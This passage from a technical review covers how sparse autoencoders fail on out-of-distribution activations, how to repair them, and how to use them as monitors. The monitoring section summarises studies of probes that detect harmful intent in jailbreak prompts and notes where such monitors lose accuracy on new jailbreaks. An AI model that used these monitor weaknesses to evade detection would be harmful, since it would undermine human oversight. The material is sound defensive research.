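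5. **Check the feature that matters.** After an alarm, measure how much of its pre-activation comes from the error. Do the same for a sample of prompts without alarms, and check in the text and the model's behaviour whether the concept is really there.

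## Finding whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault, and repairing it

An alarm shows that an activation is unusual, but not which part of the SAE fails on it. A better search through the same dictionary should find a better code if the encoder chose the wrong features, but it won't help if the dictionary's directions are wrong.

Changing one part at a time can show whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. One can keep the dictionary and replace the encoder with per-sample inference, or keep the codes and refit the dictionary to the out-of-distribution activations. If either change lowers the reconstruction error without raising L0, the part that was changed was at least partly responsible.

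### Replacing the encoder

For an activation $x$, per-sample inference looks for the code $h$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x - b_{\text{dec}} - D h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i| ,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. A common way to solve this is FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero, or with the encoder's code.
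2. Reconstruct the activation from the current coefficients and compute what is left over.
3. Take the dot product of the remainder with every dictionary direction, and change each coefficient by a small multiple $\eta$ of its dot product.
4. Move every coefficient towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero. For a fair comparison with an SAE, also set negative coefficients to zero.
5. Push the coefficients a little further in the direction they have just moved, which speeds up the search, and return to step 2. A few hundred rounds are usually enough.

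Gradient pursuit adds features one at a time, whereas FISTA adjusts all of them in every round. Suppose two dictionary directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation is exactly 5 times the first direction after the decoder bias is subtracted. An encoder that used these same directions would get dot products of 5 and 3, and with a threshold of 2 both features would fire. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.625$, FISTA gives the second feature a strength of 1.81 after one round, 1.34 after two, and eventually 0, because the first feature comes to explain nearly all of the activation. The first feature ends at 4.9 instead of 5 because of the penalty. A trained encoder can tilt its directions to avoid this particular overlap, but it can't tilt away from thousands of neighbours at once.

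Subtracting the decoder bias is correct for an activation but wrong for a steering vector, which lacks the shared component. In the earlier three-feature example, subtracting the bias of (10, 0) from the steering vector (0, 2) leaves (−10, 2). FISTA then gives the feature that means "shared component is missing" a strength of about 10, which is the same artefact the encoder produced. Without the subtraction, FISTA activates only the formality feature.

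### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by skipping such a search. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap can't be zero for an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity if it has to recover every sparse code. The theorem assumes that there are more features than dimensions, that at least two features are active at once, and that an ideal method would recover the codes with the same directions.

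For example, if three features share two dimensions and any two can be active, the encoder can't read every combination correctly. To read the first feature's strength and ignore the other two, its encoder direction needs a dot product of 1 with its own dictionary direction and 0 with each of the others. But in two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to two directions that aren't parallel. The encoder therefore has to get some combinations wrong, and training will favour accuracy on the common ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states in a formal definition that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

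O'Neill and colleagues simulated 16 features in 8 dimensions and gave each method the true dictionary. A multilayer encoder matched the true codes nearly 10% better than a linear one, and optimising the codes separately for each sample did best. They also trained an SAE with a multilayer encoder on GPT-2 small. It had slightly lower error than an ordinary SAE (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active features, and its features had a median interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6.

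That comparison changes the dictionary as well as the encoder, because each SAE learned both. A third dictionary, trained with per-sample inference, also scored only about 0.6, perhaps because of poor tuning. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the dictionary fixed, a better search hardly reduced the error on ordinary text.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

The encoder could matter more on unusual activations, since training fits it to the feature combinations in the training text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies compositional shift, in which every concept is familiar but some combinations are new. In language, an example might be a request for drug doses written as a sonnet.

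They used artificial activations, so they knew which concepts each one contained. Each activation combined a few active concepts, often ten, from a list of between 50 and 10,000, and a random matrix projected them into fewer dimensions. The first concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing. They scored codes by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned feature with one true concept and averages the correlations between their strengths. A perfect code scores 1.

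FISTA solved the problem at every size when it used the true dictionary. A classifier trained on its codes correctly predicted whether the first concept was stronger than 0.5 in about 97% of the held-out combinations. With an SAE's dictionary, FISTA did about as badly as the SAE's own encoder, and both had an MCC of roughly 0.15–0.4. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned a dictionary without an SAE, by alternating between running FISTA and updating the directions. This method reached an MCC of 0.75–0.95 when the number of concepts was not too large.

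The paper attributes the failure to the dictionary because changing the dictionary while keeping FISTA made recovery nearly perfect, while changing the encoder and keeping the dictionary made little difference. The SAEs' dictionary directions had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way. Many of the SAEs also recovered the concepts poorly on familiar combinations, so the new combinations mostly revealed flaws the dictionary already had.

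A dictionary can reconstruct training activations well but fail when concepts appear in new combinations. Suppose (1, 0) represents drug doses and (0, 1) represents clinical prose, and the two always occur together at equal strength in training. An SAE can then reconstruct every training activation with one feature along (1, 1). If drug doses appear in a sonnet, giving the activation (2, 0), the closest reconstruction the SAE can produce is (1, 1), which misses half of the activation's squared length. FISTA gives the same answer because the dictionary contains no direction that would do better.

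#### How much of the blame the encoder deserves

The encoders were also at fault. With 5,000 concepts and ten active at once, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 features, of which 0.9% were correct, and the JumpReLU SAE activated about 300, of which 0.5% were correct. Both SAEs therefore had only one or two correct features per activation. The TopK SAE activated the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct.

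Replacing the encoder with FISTA can also help more than the main experiments suggest. Those experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried other values, some SAE dictionaries with 5,000 concepts improved from an MCC of about 0.25 with the encoder to 0.4 with FISTA, though this is still far below the result with the true dictionary.

TopK was an exception at small sizes. With 100 concepts, its dictionary directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and dictionary learning initialized with them started at an MCC of 0.87. Yet only about half of the features its encoder selected were correct, and in another experiment with 100 concepts, the MCC of TopK codes levelled off at 0.35–0.45. If these runs are comparable, the encoder was weaker than the dictionary here.

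A more powerful encoder didn't solve the problem either. In a toy setting with three concepts, adding a hidden layer made recovery nearly perfect on familiar combinations and completely wrong on the new one. The SAE assigned each activation from the new combination to a combination from the training data. An encoder can therefore have almost no amortisation gap on ordinary activations but a large one on unusual ones.

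More training data didn't help the SAEs, though it raised the alternating method's MCC from about 0.5 to 0.98. But the extra data was missing the same combinations of concepts as the original data. The result therefore doesn't show whether an SAE would learn better directions from data in which the concepts also occur separately, which is probably the more useful question for choosing training text.

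#### Language models

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared classifiers on eight text datasets. They trained each classifier on codes from the alternating method, codes from an SAE, or the original activations, and report these average accuracies over three runs:

| Model | Dictionary size | Alternating method | SAE | Original activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
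| Pythia 70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, the alternating method beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the original activations on six. The Pythia difference of 0.17 points is about as large as the variation between runs. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than for public SAEs.

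These results show that FISTA is practical with 16,384 features, but not that the dictionary causes failures on unusual text, because the test text was ordinary and each method had its own dictionary and its own way of finding codes. The evidence that SAE dictionaries are at fault is strong for artificial data with random directions, but this remains unproven for language models.

### Measuring a shift in the main directions

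Unfamiliar text can also change which directions carry most of an activation's length. For instance, directions for amounts and legal terms might matter much more in financial filings than in web text. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how badly a dictionary fits activations after such a change, and a repair that needs no training.

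They start from the second-moment matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$ of the activations. Its top $r$ eigenvectors span the $r$-dimensional subspace that holds the most squared length. Let $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ be the projection onto this subspace for the unusual activations, and $\Pi_{\text{ID}}$ the same for ordinary ones. The dictionary has main directions too, the top $r$ singular vectors of the decoder matrix, with projection $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$. The faithfulness gap is the distance

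$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) = \|\Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F ,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ if they are perpendicular.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits how far the activations' main subspace can move:

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{ID}}) \leq \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{ID}}}\,\|M_{\text{OOD}} - M_{\text{ID}}\|_F .$$

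Here $\gamma_{\text{ID}}$ is the difference between the $r$-th and the next eigenvalue of $M_{\text{ID}}$. A small change in the second moments can't rotate the $r$ dominant directions of the ordinary activations far unless these two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

The other bound relates the gap to the projection loss $L(\Pi) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \Pi x\|_2^2$, the squared length lost when unusual activations are projected onto a subspace:

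$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{OOD}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\leq\; L(\Pi_{\text{dec}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{OOD}}) \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2 .$$

The middle term is the loss beyond that of the best possible $r$-dimensional subspace, $\gamma_{\text{OOD}}$ is the eigenvalue difference for the unusual activations, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are their largest and smallest eigenvalues. Any misalignment adds loss, and the added loss grows with the square of the gap. With two dimensions, $r = 1$, eigenvalues of 100 and 20, and an angle of 30 degrees between the subspaces, $\Delta^2$ is 0.5 and the extra loss is exactly 20. In a language model the upper bound may be very loose, because massive activations can make $\lambda_1$ very large.

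#### What the gap means for an SAE

Projection loss differs from the SAE's reconstruction error. The 24,576 features of the SAE that Lim and colleagues trained for GPT-2 small can span all 768 of the model's dimensions, even if the SAE's 64 main directions are badly placed.

Their own measurements suggest that the gap is more informative for transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, than for SAEs. The table gives the gap for $r = 64$, where the largest possible gap is 11.31. The last column is an estimate of the gap between two random subspaces, $\sqrt{2r(1 - r/d)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the full space.

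| Model and method | Ordinary text | Financial filings | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, transcoder | 5.89 | 9.79 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2 small, SAE | 9.76 | 10.98 | 10.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B, transcoder | 7.73 | 10.75 | 11.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B, SAE | 9.95 | 11.10 | 11.1 |

The SAEs' main directions are only slightly better aligned with ordinary activations than random directions would be, so these SAEs fit poorly with the argument that an SAE starts out aligned and a shift then rotates the activations away from it. The gap of 10.98 is less alarming when compared with the gap of 9.76 on ordinary text.

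### Rotating and refitting the dictionary

The repair changes the decoder and leaves the encoder alone. It uses about 2,000 unlabelled prompts of the unusual kind and has two steps.

**Rotate.** Let $U_{\text{dec}}$ hold the dictionary's main directions and $U_{\text{OOD}}$ those of the unusual activations. The rotated dictionary is

$$\tilde{W} = U_{\text{OOD}}\, T\, U_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}} .$$

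Read from right to left, the formula expresses each feature's direction in terms of the dictionary's main directions, applies a rotation or reflection $T$, and places the result in the new subspace. The method chooses the $T$ that keeps the dictionary as close as possible to the original, which takes one singular value decomposition. The gap is then zero, apart from errors in estimating the new subspace. The method discards any part of a feature's direction that lies outside the $r$ main directions.

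**Refit.** With the codes $f(x)$ fixed, finding the best dictionary $W$ and bias $b$ is a regression problem:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \|x_j - W f(x_j) - b\|_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{g}}\,\|(I - \Pi_{\text{OOD}})W\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\text{p}}\,\|W - \tilde{W}\|_F^2 .$$

The first penalty discourages directions outside the new subspace, and the second keeps the dictionary near its rotated version. A formula gives the solution, so no training is needed. A refit uses $N = 2{,}048$ activations, far fewer than the number of features, and a feature that never fires on them keeps its rotated direction.

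#### Results

Lim and colleagues measure the output change as the absolute change in the model's prediction error when the reconstruction replaces the activation. They also compute a causal score. With $\ell_{\text{all}}$ for the model's score for a target token when it runs on the full reconstruction, $\ell_{-32}$ for the score after removing the top 32 features, and $\ell_{\text{none}}$ for the score after removing every feature, it is

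$$\frac{\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{-32}}{|\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{none}}|} .$$

They count a higher value as more faithful. These are the results for TopK SAEs before and after the repair:

| Model | Text | Causal score | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Newer web text | 0.796 → 0.871 | 0.0185 → 0.0011 |
| GPT-2 small | Financial filings | 0.667 → 0.809 | 0.0089 → 0.0037 |
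| GPT-2 small | Prompts that induce hallucinations | 1.134 → 1.303 | 0.0406 → 0.0017 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Newer web text | 1.536 → 1.677 | 0.0216 → 0.0207 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Financial filings | 1.690 → 1.946 | 0.0170 → 0.0098 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Prompts that induce hallucinations | 1.425 → 1.885 | 0.0252 → 0.0163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts that induce hallucinations | 0.789 → 0.794 | 0.0652 → 0.0602 |

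Every number improves, and for GPT-2 the drop in output change is large. On Llama, the only large model in the study and the only one tested with a public SAE, the output change falls by just 8% and the causal score hardly moves. With 1,000 prompts and a single random seed, an improvement that small could be noise. Fine-tuning the Llama SAE did no better than the closed-form repair, with an output change of 0.0609, and took five and a half hours instead of 30 seconds.

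The causal score is also an odd measure of faithfulness. A value above 1 means that removing 32 features lowers the target token's score more than removing all of them. The remaining features must together lower the token's score, and it isn't obvious that an SAE with a causal score of 1.9 describes the model better than one with 1.4.

Some of the improvement is unrelated to distribution shift. When Lim and colleagues applied the same repair to held-out ordinary text, the causal score of Pythia's SAE rose from 1.438 to 1.508. Anyone using this repair as a diagnostic should therefore run it on ordinary text too, and attribute only the gain beyond that baseline to the unusual text.

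#### A gap of zero is not the goal

In one experiment, on a GPT-2 transcoder and the hallucination prompts, Lim and colleagues tested each step separately:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | Causal score | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotate only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Rotate and refit | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Fully closing the gap lowered the causal score from 0.74 to 0.44, probably because the rotation had squeezed all 24,576 feature directions into 32 dimensions. Refitting without rotating left most of the gap but still achieved about half of the full method's gain in causal score and 90% of its reduction in output change.

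Rotation sometimes helps. For GPT-2's SAE, using 512 dimensions instead of 32 and skipping the refit improved both measures. In four of the six settings for GPT-2 and Pythia SAEs, the selected version only rotated the dictionary. But a gap of zero can accompany either a better or a worse causal score, so the gap is a poor way to judge a repair. An ordinary regression refit is simpler and is a natural first attempt.

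### Spurious features keep firing

The repair doesn't change the encoder, so every code stays the same. If a feature for legal contracts fires at strength 6 on a misspelled story about a dog, it still fires at strength 6 afterwards. The repair may give the feature a less harmful direction, which improves the reconstruction and reduces the effect of removing the feature. But someone reading the feature names still sees the same list with the same mistakes.

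The list may even become less accurate, because a feature whose direction has changed may no longer do what its name suggests. Lim and colleagues checked this for nine features of the GPT-2 transcoder, three each for nationalities, first names and professions. On new prompts, a feature's direct effect on the related tokens kept its sign in 93–96% of cases. The features also favoured tokens from their own category slightly more than before, and the average for nationalities rose from 1.31 to 1.39.

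A case study in the same paper shows a much larger gain, but it is weaker evidence than the result for the nine features. On a prompt where the next word is "American", three features had a combined preference for nationality words of −0.55 before the repair and +1.39 after it. The researchers chose those three features by their effect after the repair, which favours the repaired dictionary. They chose the nine features using the original dictionary and separate text.

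### Training on more suitable data

The alternatives to a closed-form repair all involve training. The table compares their costs and results for Pythia 1.4B's SAE on financial filings, again from Lim and colleagues:

| Repair | Data | Time | Causal score | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.690 | 0.0170 |
| Fine-tune the SAE | 5 million tokens | 12 minutes | 1.832 | 0.0131 |
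| Retrain from scratch | 100 million tokens | 4 hours | 1.848 | 0.0261 |
| Add a residual booster | 100 million tokens | 4 hours | 1.598 | 0.0152 |
| Retrain on the model's own text | 100 million tokens | 4 hours | 1.769 | 0.0205 |
| Rotate, with or without refitting | About 2,000 prompts | 3 seconds | 1.946 | 0.0098 |

The three seconds don't include the search for good settings, which the researchers repeated for each kind of text. An SAE retrained from scratch changed the output more than the unrepaired SAE did, so training on suitable text doesn't guarantee a good SAE.

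Unlike the closed-form repair, fine-tuning and retraining change the encoder, so they can remove spurious firings. None of the scores in the table measures whether they do.

#### Fine-tuning and boosters

Fine-tuning an SAE on a new domain can seriously worsen its reconstruction of general text, which becomes out-of-distribution for it. This table doesn't show that effect. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on a billion tokens of United Nations debates. Its FVU on the debates fell from about 0.31 to 0.15, but on general web text its FVU rose from 0.28 to 0.49 and its L0 from 50 to 81.

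Their alternative is a residual booster, a small second SAE that reads the same activation but learns to predict the first SAE's error:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{total}} = \hat{x} + \hat{e}(x) , \qquad \hat{e}(x) \approx x - \hat{x} .$$

The booster has 1,024 features, about five of them active at a time, and no decoder bias, so it contributes nothing unless a feature fires. Here is how it changed the FVU of the Qwen SAE:

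| Text | FVU before | FVU with booster | FVU on general text with booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Russian | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| UN debates | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

On Russian text, the model's prediction error with the reconstruction inserted fell from 4.72 to 2.06. General text was almost unaffected, and running all three boosters together made little difference to any of the results. With a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, which was already better at Russian, the error fell much less, from 0.34 to 0.29.

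Adding 1,024 new features to the original SAE and training only those worked about as well as a booster, with slightly lower error on chemistry and Russian but more active features. The booster's main advantage is therefore that it uses fewer active features. Boosters also need a lot of training data. Koriagin and colleagues found that boosters trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and that this interference became small after about 200 million. Lim and colleagues trained the boosters in their comparison on 100 million tokens, so more training might have improved them.

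Boosters can add features for concepts that the original SAE lacks. The chemistry booster learned a feature for oxygen in chemical contexts, while the most similar features in the original SAE were for numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. But the original encoder is unchanged, so if a feature for people's names fired on oxygen before, it will still fire alongside the correct new feature.

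#### Training on the model's own text

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes training SAEs on text the model generates itself, using 100 million tokens for most models and 150 million for Llama 8B. This avoids having to guess which external corpus best represents what the model has learned. Lim and colleagues got mixed results with this approach in their comparisons. For GPT-2's SAE, it lowered the output change on filings and hallucination prompts but raised it on newer web text, and it lowered the causal score in two of the three cases.

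This is roughly as expected, because the method addresses a mismatch between the SAE's training text and the model's usual text. A model generating freely will rarely produce adversarial prompts or the activations that steering causes, so training an SAE on its output doesn't specifically prepare the SAE for them.

#### SAEs for one domain

If all the text comes from one field, a separate SAE for that field may be the better choice. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained clinical SAEs on about 50 million tokens from 195,000 medical questions and answers, at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. On medical text, they explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at every L0. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and inner-ear hair cells, whereas many of the Gemma Scope features the paper lists for the same text were for words such as "often" or "used".

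Some of this advantage may come from the format. Most of the training examples are exam questions with a uniform structure, which an SAE trained on nothing else can learn very well. Clinical notes or conversations with patients could be harder to learn.

These SAEs leave less dark matter, but most of what remains is nonlinear. Larger dictionaries barely reduce nonlinear error in the middle layers, so a booster is unlikely to remove much of it either. This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain needs, because nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions.

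### Matching the fault to the shift

These studies changed the activations in different ways, which is why they seem to disagree about what goes wrong. A bare steering vector lacks the component that ordinary activations share, so the encoder's biases are wrong for it even if every dictionary direction is right. A new combination of concepts exposes dictionary directions that merge concepts which used to occur together, and a better encoder can't separate those concepts. Text from a new domain changes which directions matter most, and may also contain concepts that the SAE has no feature for.

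The experiments also couldn't have blamed the same part. Lim and colleagues never change the encoder, so they can't find an encoder fault. Barin-Pacela and colleagues find a dictionary fault by comparing with a true dictionary, which no language model provides. None of these studies runs both swaps on the same unusual activations from a language model, though this would be easy to do. The invented FVU values below show what the result might look like when the SAE's usual FVU is 0.22:

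| Codes | Original dictionary | Refitted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| From the encoder | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| From FISTA | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Here the dictionary accounts for most of the problem. If FISTA alone had lowered the FVU to 0.25, the encoder would have been the main cause. The comparison is fair only if L0 is similar in all four cells and the FVU is measured on activations held out from the refit, since a regression with thousands of features can fit a small sample almost perfectly. Measuring the same four numbers on ordinary text gives a baseline for how much each swap helps.

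If neither swap helps, the concept may be missing from the dictionary. One can then test whether a linear map predicts more of the error on the unusual text than on ordinary text. Neither swap detects an encoder fault that leaves the FVU normal, so one still has to check the feature against the text or the model's behaviour.

| Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same features lead the code of every steering vector | Encode a vector of zeros | Encode activations with and without the vector, then subtract |
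| High error on activations whose concepts the dictionary contains | Run FISTA on the same dictionary at a similar L0 | Use the FISTA codes, or train a stronger encoder on varied text |
| Familiar concepts give poor readings in new combinations, and FISTA doesn't help | Compare the error when the concepts occur together and apart | Retrain on text that contains them apart (promising but untested) |
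| High error throughout a new domain, although the expected features fire | Refit the dictionary with the codes fixed, and score it on new activations | Keep the refit, with a rotation if it also improves the model's output |
| Concepts from a new domain have no feature | Predict the error from the activation with a linear map | Add a booster, or train an SAE for that domain |
| A feature fires without its concept, but the error is normal | Check the text, and suppress the feature to see what changes | Retrain the encoder or ignore the feature, since refitting the dictionary leaves it active |

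## Using sparse autoencoders to monitor a model in unusual conditions

A monitor checks every request or response for some property, and it has to keep working when the inputs change. If people know the property in advance, they can train a linear probe on labelled activations, which takes little compute and needs no SAE. An SAE is worth adding only if its features transfer better to unfamiliar inputs, or if they reveal something that nobody thought to label.

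### Detecting harmful intent in new jailbreaks

In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features transfer by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A dense probe uses every coordinate of an activation, so it has many chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The team expected a probe on a few SAE features to have fewer such chances and therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

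A prompt kept its harmful label even if a jailbreak succeeded and the model complied. To make the harmless examples harder too, the team placed harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. They kept some datasets, jailbreaks and instructions for the out-of-distribution test:

| | Training | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |
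| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only look toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and an adversarial suffix | Two others |
| Innocent instructions | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals, or list synonyms |

Dense probes at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No probe on a single feature from the public SAEs could fit even the training set. Probes on five or more features came close to the dense probes, and with about 20 features they were nearly perfect on in-distribution prompts. But they did distinctly worse on out-of-distribution prompts, while the dense probes' AUROC barely fell, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

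The SAEs' training data was one possible cause. The public SAEs for this model were trained on its activations on web text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and the best single feature sometimes nearly matched that probe. Retraining from scratch on chat data worked about equally well, and adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

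#### What the reconstruction loses

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. The table shows how much worse these probes did than probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the public SAE lowers the out-of-distribution score from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe would then rank about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, instead of one in 1,000. Someone who tested the SAE only on familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss.

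The SAE may be losing more of the relevant information on unfamiliar prompts, or it may lose the same direction everywhere, with familiar prompts containing enough other clues to make up for it. To tell which, one can split the original probe's score into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error, as with a feature's pre-activation. If the part from the error is much larger on the new prompts, the SAE is failing on them in particular. If it is about the same on both sets, the loss was already present on familiar prompts but mattered only after the shift.

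### Does the result count against SAEs?

Neel Nanda, who co-authored the study, argues that a complete, crisp decomposition into interpretable concepts should have worked better. He would have accepted a slightly worse SAE probe, but he takes the large gap as a sign that the SAE did not find the right concepts. In his view, either harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or the SAE learned it badly. His pessimism also comes from failures on other tasks and known defects such as missing features.

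Sam Marks of Anthropic disagrees with him, arguing that sparse probing tests whether classifiers transfer better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That might be false, so a probe on a few SAE features might transfer no better than a dense probe even if the SAE decomposed every activation perfectly.

In an early version of the DeepMind data, for example, only the harmless examples contained questions, and the harmful ones were all instructions. The team noticed this because one of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to detect question marks. A sparse probe trained on the uncleaned data could have relied on that feature and then failed on harmful questions. This could happen without any fault in the SAE's decomposition, because a perfect SAE could well have such a feature too.

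Marks seems right about sparse probes, but his argument doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions. Those probes can use everything the SAE preserves, so they would lose nothing if the SAE were complete. The loss of 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts is therefore better evidence of an incomplete decomposition than any of the sparse results. It doesn't show whether the active features were labeled correctly.

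Another participant in the discussion points out that a dense probe learns the labellers' definition of harm, while the SAE might have learned the model's own, slightly different one. Comparing how well the two methods predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would test this and would be a useful measure of faithfulness. But someone building a monitor for harmful requests usually cares about the human definition, and the dense probe is clearly better at detecting harm in that sense.

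### Other shifts in the data

Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried something similar but had language models judge the features. They compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. For eight of these, they also made or found test sets with the same classification task but different-looking inputs. Three were in another language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were harder versions of standard language tests.

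Logistic regression on the original activations generally transferred better than an SAE probe. To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which the SAE probe had done badly and picked the eight features that best separated the classes in training. One language model described each feature, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with a lower rank for features that seemed likely to fail after the distribution shift.

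In one task, a probe trained on English sentences had to detect the phrase "living room" in another language. The top-ranked feature fired on mentions of living rooms and the bottom one on scientific equipment. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on the shifted test by 0.024. On a task about logical entailment, pruning raised it by 0.052. On the third task, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Feature names can therefore help remove accidental patterns from a probe, but these gains are relative to the unpruned SAE probe, which performed worse than the ordinary probe.

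Kantamneni and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for SAE probes when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a strong enough baseline. They warn that low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE will be.

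#### Questions with no answer

The evidence on linear probes is mixed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered from the information given. They selected features and trained linear probes on 2,000 reading-comprehension questions, then tested both on other kinds of question. At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on the original dataset, compared with 90% for linear probes.

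The results on the other datasets varied widely. A few features matched the linear probe on a similar reading test. Several features and the probe did well on equations, where an unanswerable problem contains an undefined variable. Some features did fairly well on questions about the ages of famous and unknown people, where the linear probe did badly. The features did poorly on yes/no questions.

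The SAE contained good features for some of these datasets, even at layer 20, where results were generally worse. But they were not the features that had performed best on the original questions. Combining several of the original features improved accuracy on familiar questions but did not beat the best single feature on unfamiliar ones.

Such a feature is useful for monitoring only if someone can identify it before the unusual inputs arrive. Searching for it afterwards also requires new labelled examples for the final test, because the feature's score on the examples used to choose it will be too high. If all 131,000 features in an SAE gave random, independent answers to 200 questions, the best would still get about 65% right.

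### Monitors that transferred

#### Topics in a response

Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built a monitor that labels the topic of each token while a model writes. A company could use it to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. They trained it while Gemma 3 models read 7,000 conversations written by another language model, then ran it unchanged while the Gemma models wrote their own responses.

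A language model computes the activation at a token from that token and the ones before it, in the same way whether it is reading the text or has just generated it, so generating text doesn't in itself make activations unusual. The activations shift because Gemma's responses are longer than the training responses and worded differently. This is a much milder change than a new jailbreak or a steering vector.

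The monitor passes 150 features from each of the last ten layers to a small network that tracks the topic. Mallagundla and Patel also trained the same networks on the original activations. The table compares the two versions for Gemma 3 4B, using the features whose strengths differed most between topics. "On topic" is the share of tokens in Gemma's own responses that the monitor assigned to a topic the user had asked about. The parameter counts for the SAE version include the 3.84 million needed to compute its features.

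| Network | F1 with SAE | F1 without | On topic with SAE | On topic without | Parameters with SAE | Parameters without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 5.9 million | 20.7 million |
| Convolutional | 95.5% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 7.4 million | 9.7 million |
| Transformer | 95.0% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 88.3% | 5.2 million | 7.6 million |

The monitor was accurate even without the SAE. The SAE made the monitor smaller, but mainly by reducing its input from 25,600 numbers to 1,500. Another way of compressing the activations to 1,500 numbers might have worked as well, but the study didn't test one.

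The method of choosing features mattered more than whether the monitor used an SAE. When Mallagundla and Patel instead chose the features with the largest total strength, the recurrent network assigned 96.3% of tokens in the other model's responses to a requested topic, but only 69.4% in Gemma's. The score also measures only whether the assigned topics match the user's request. Gemma's responses have no topic labels of their own, so the score can't show whether the monitor detected a change of topic at the right word.

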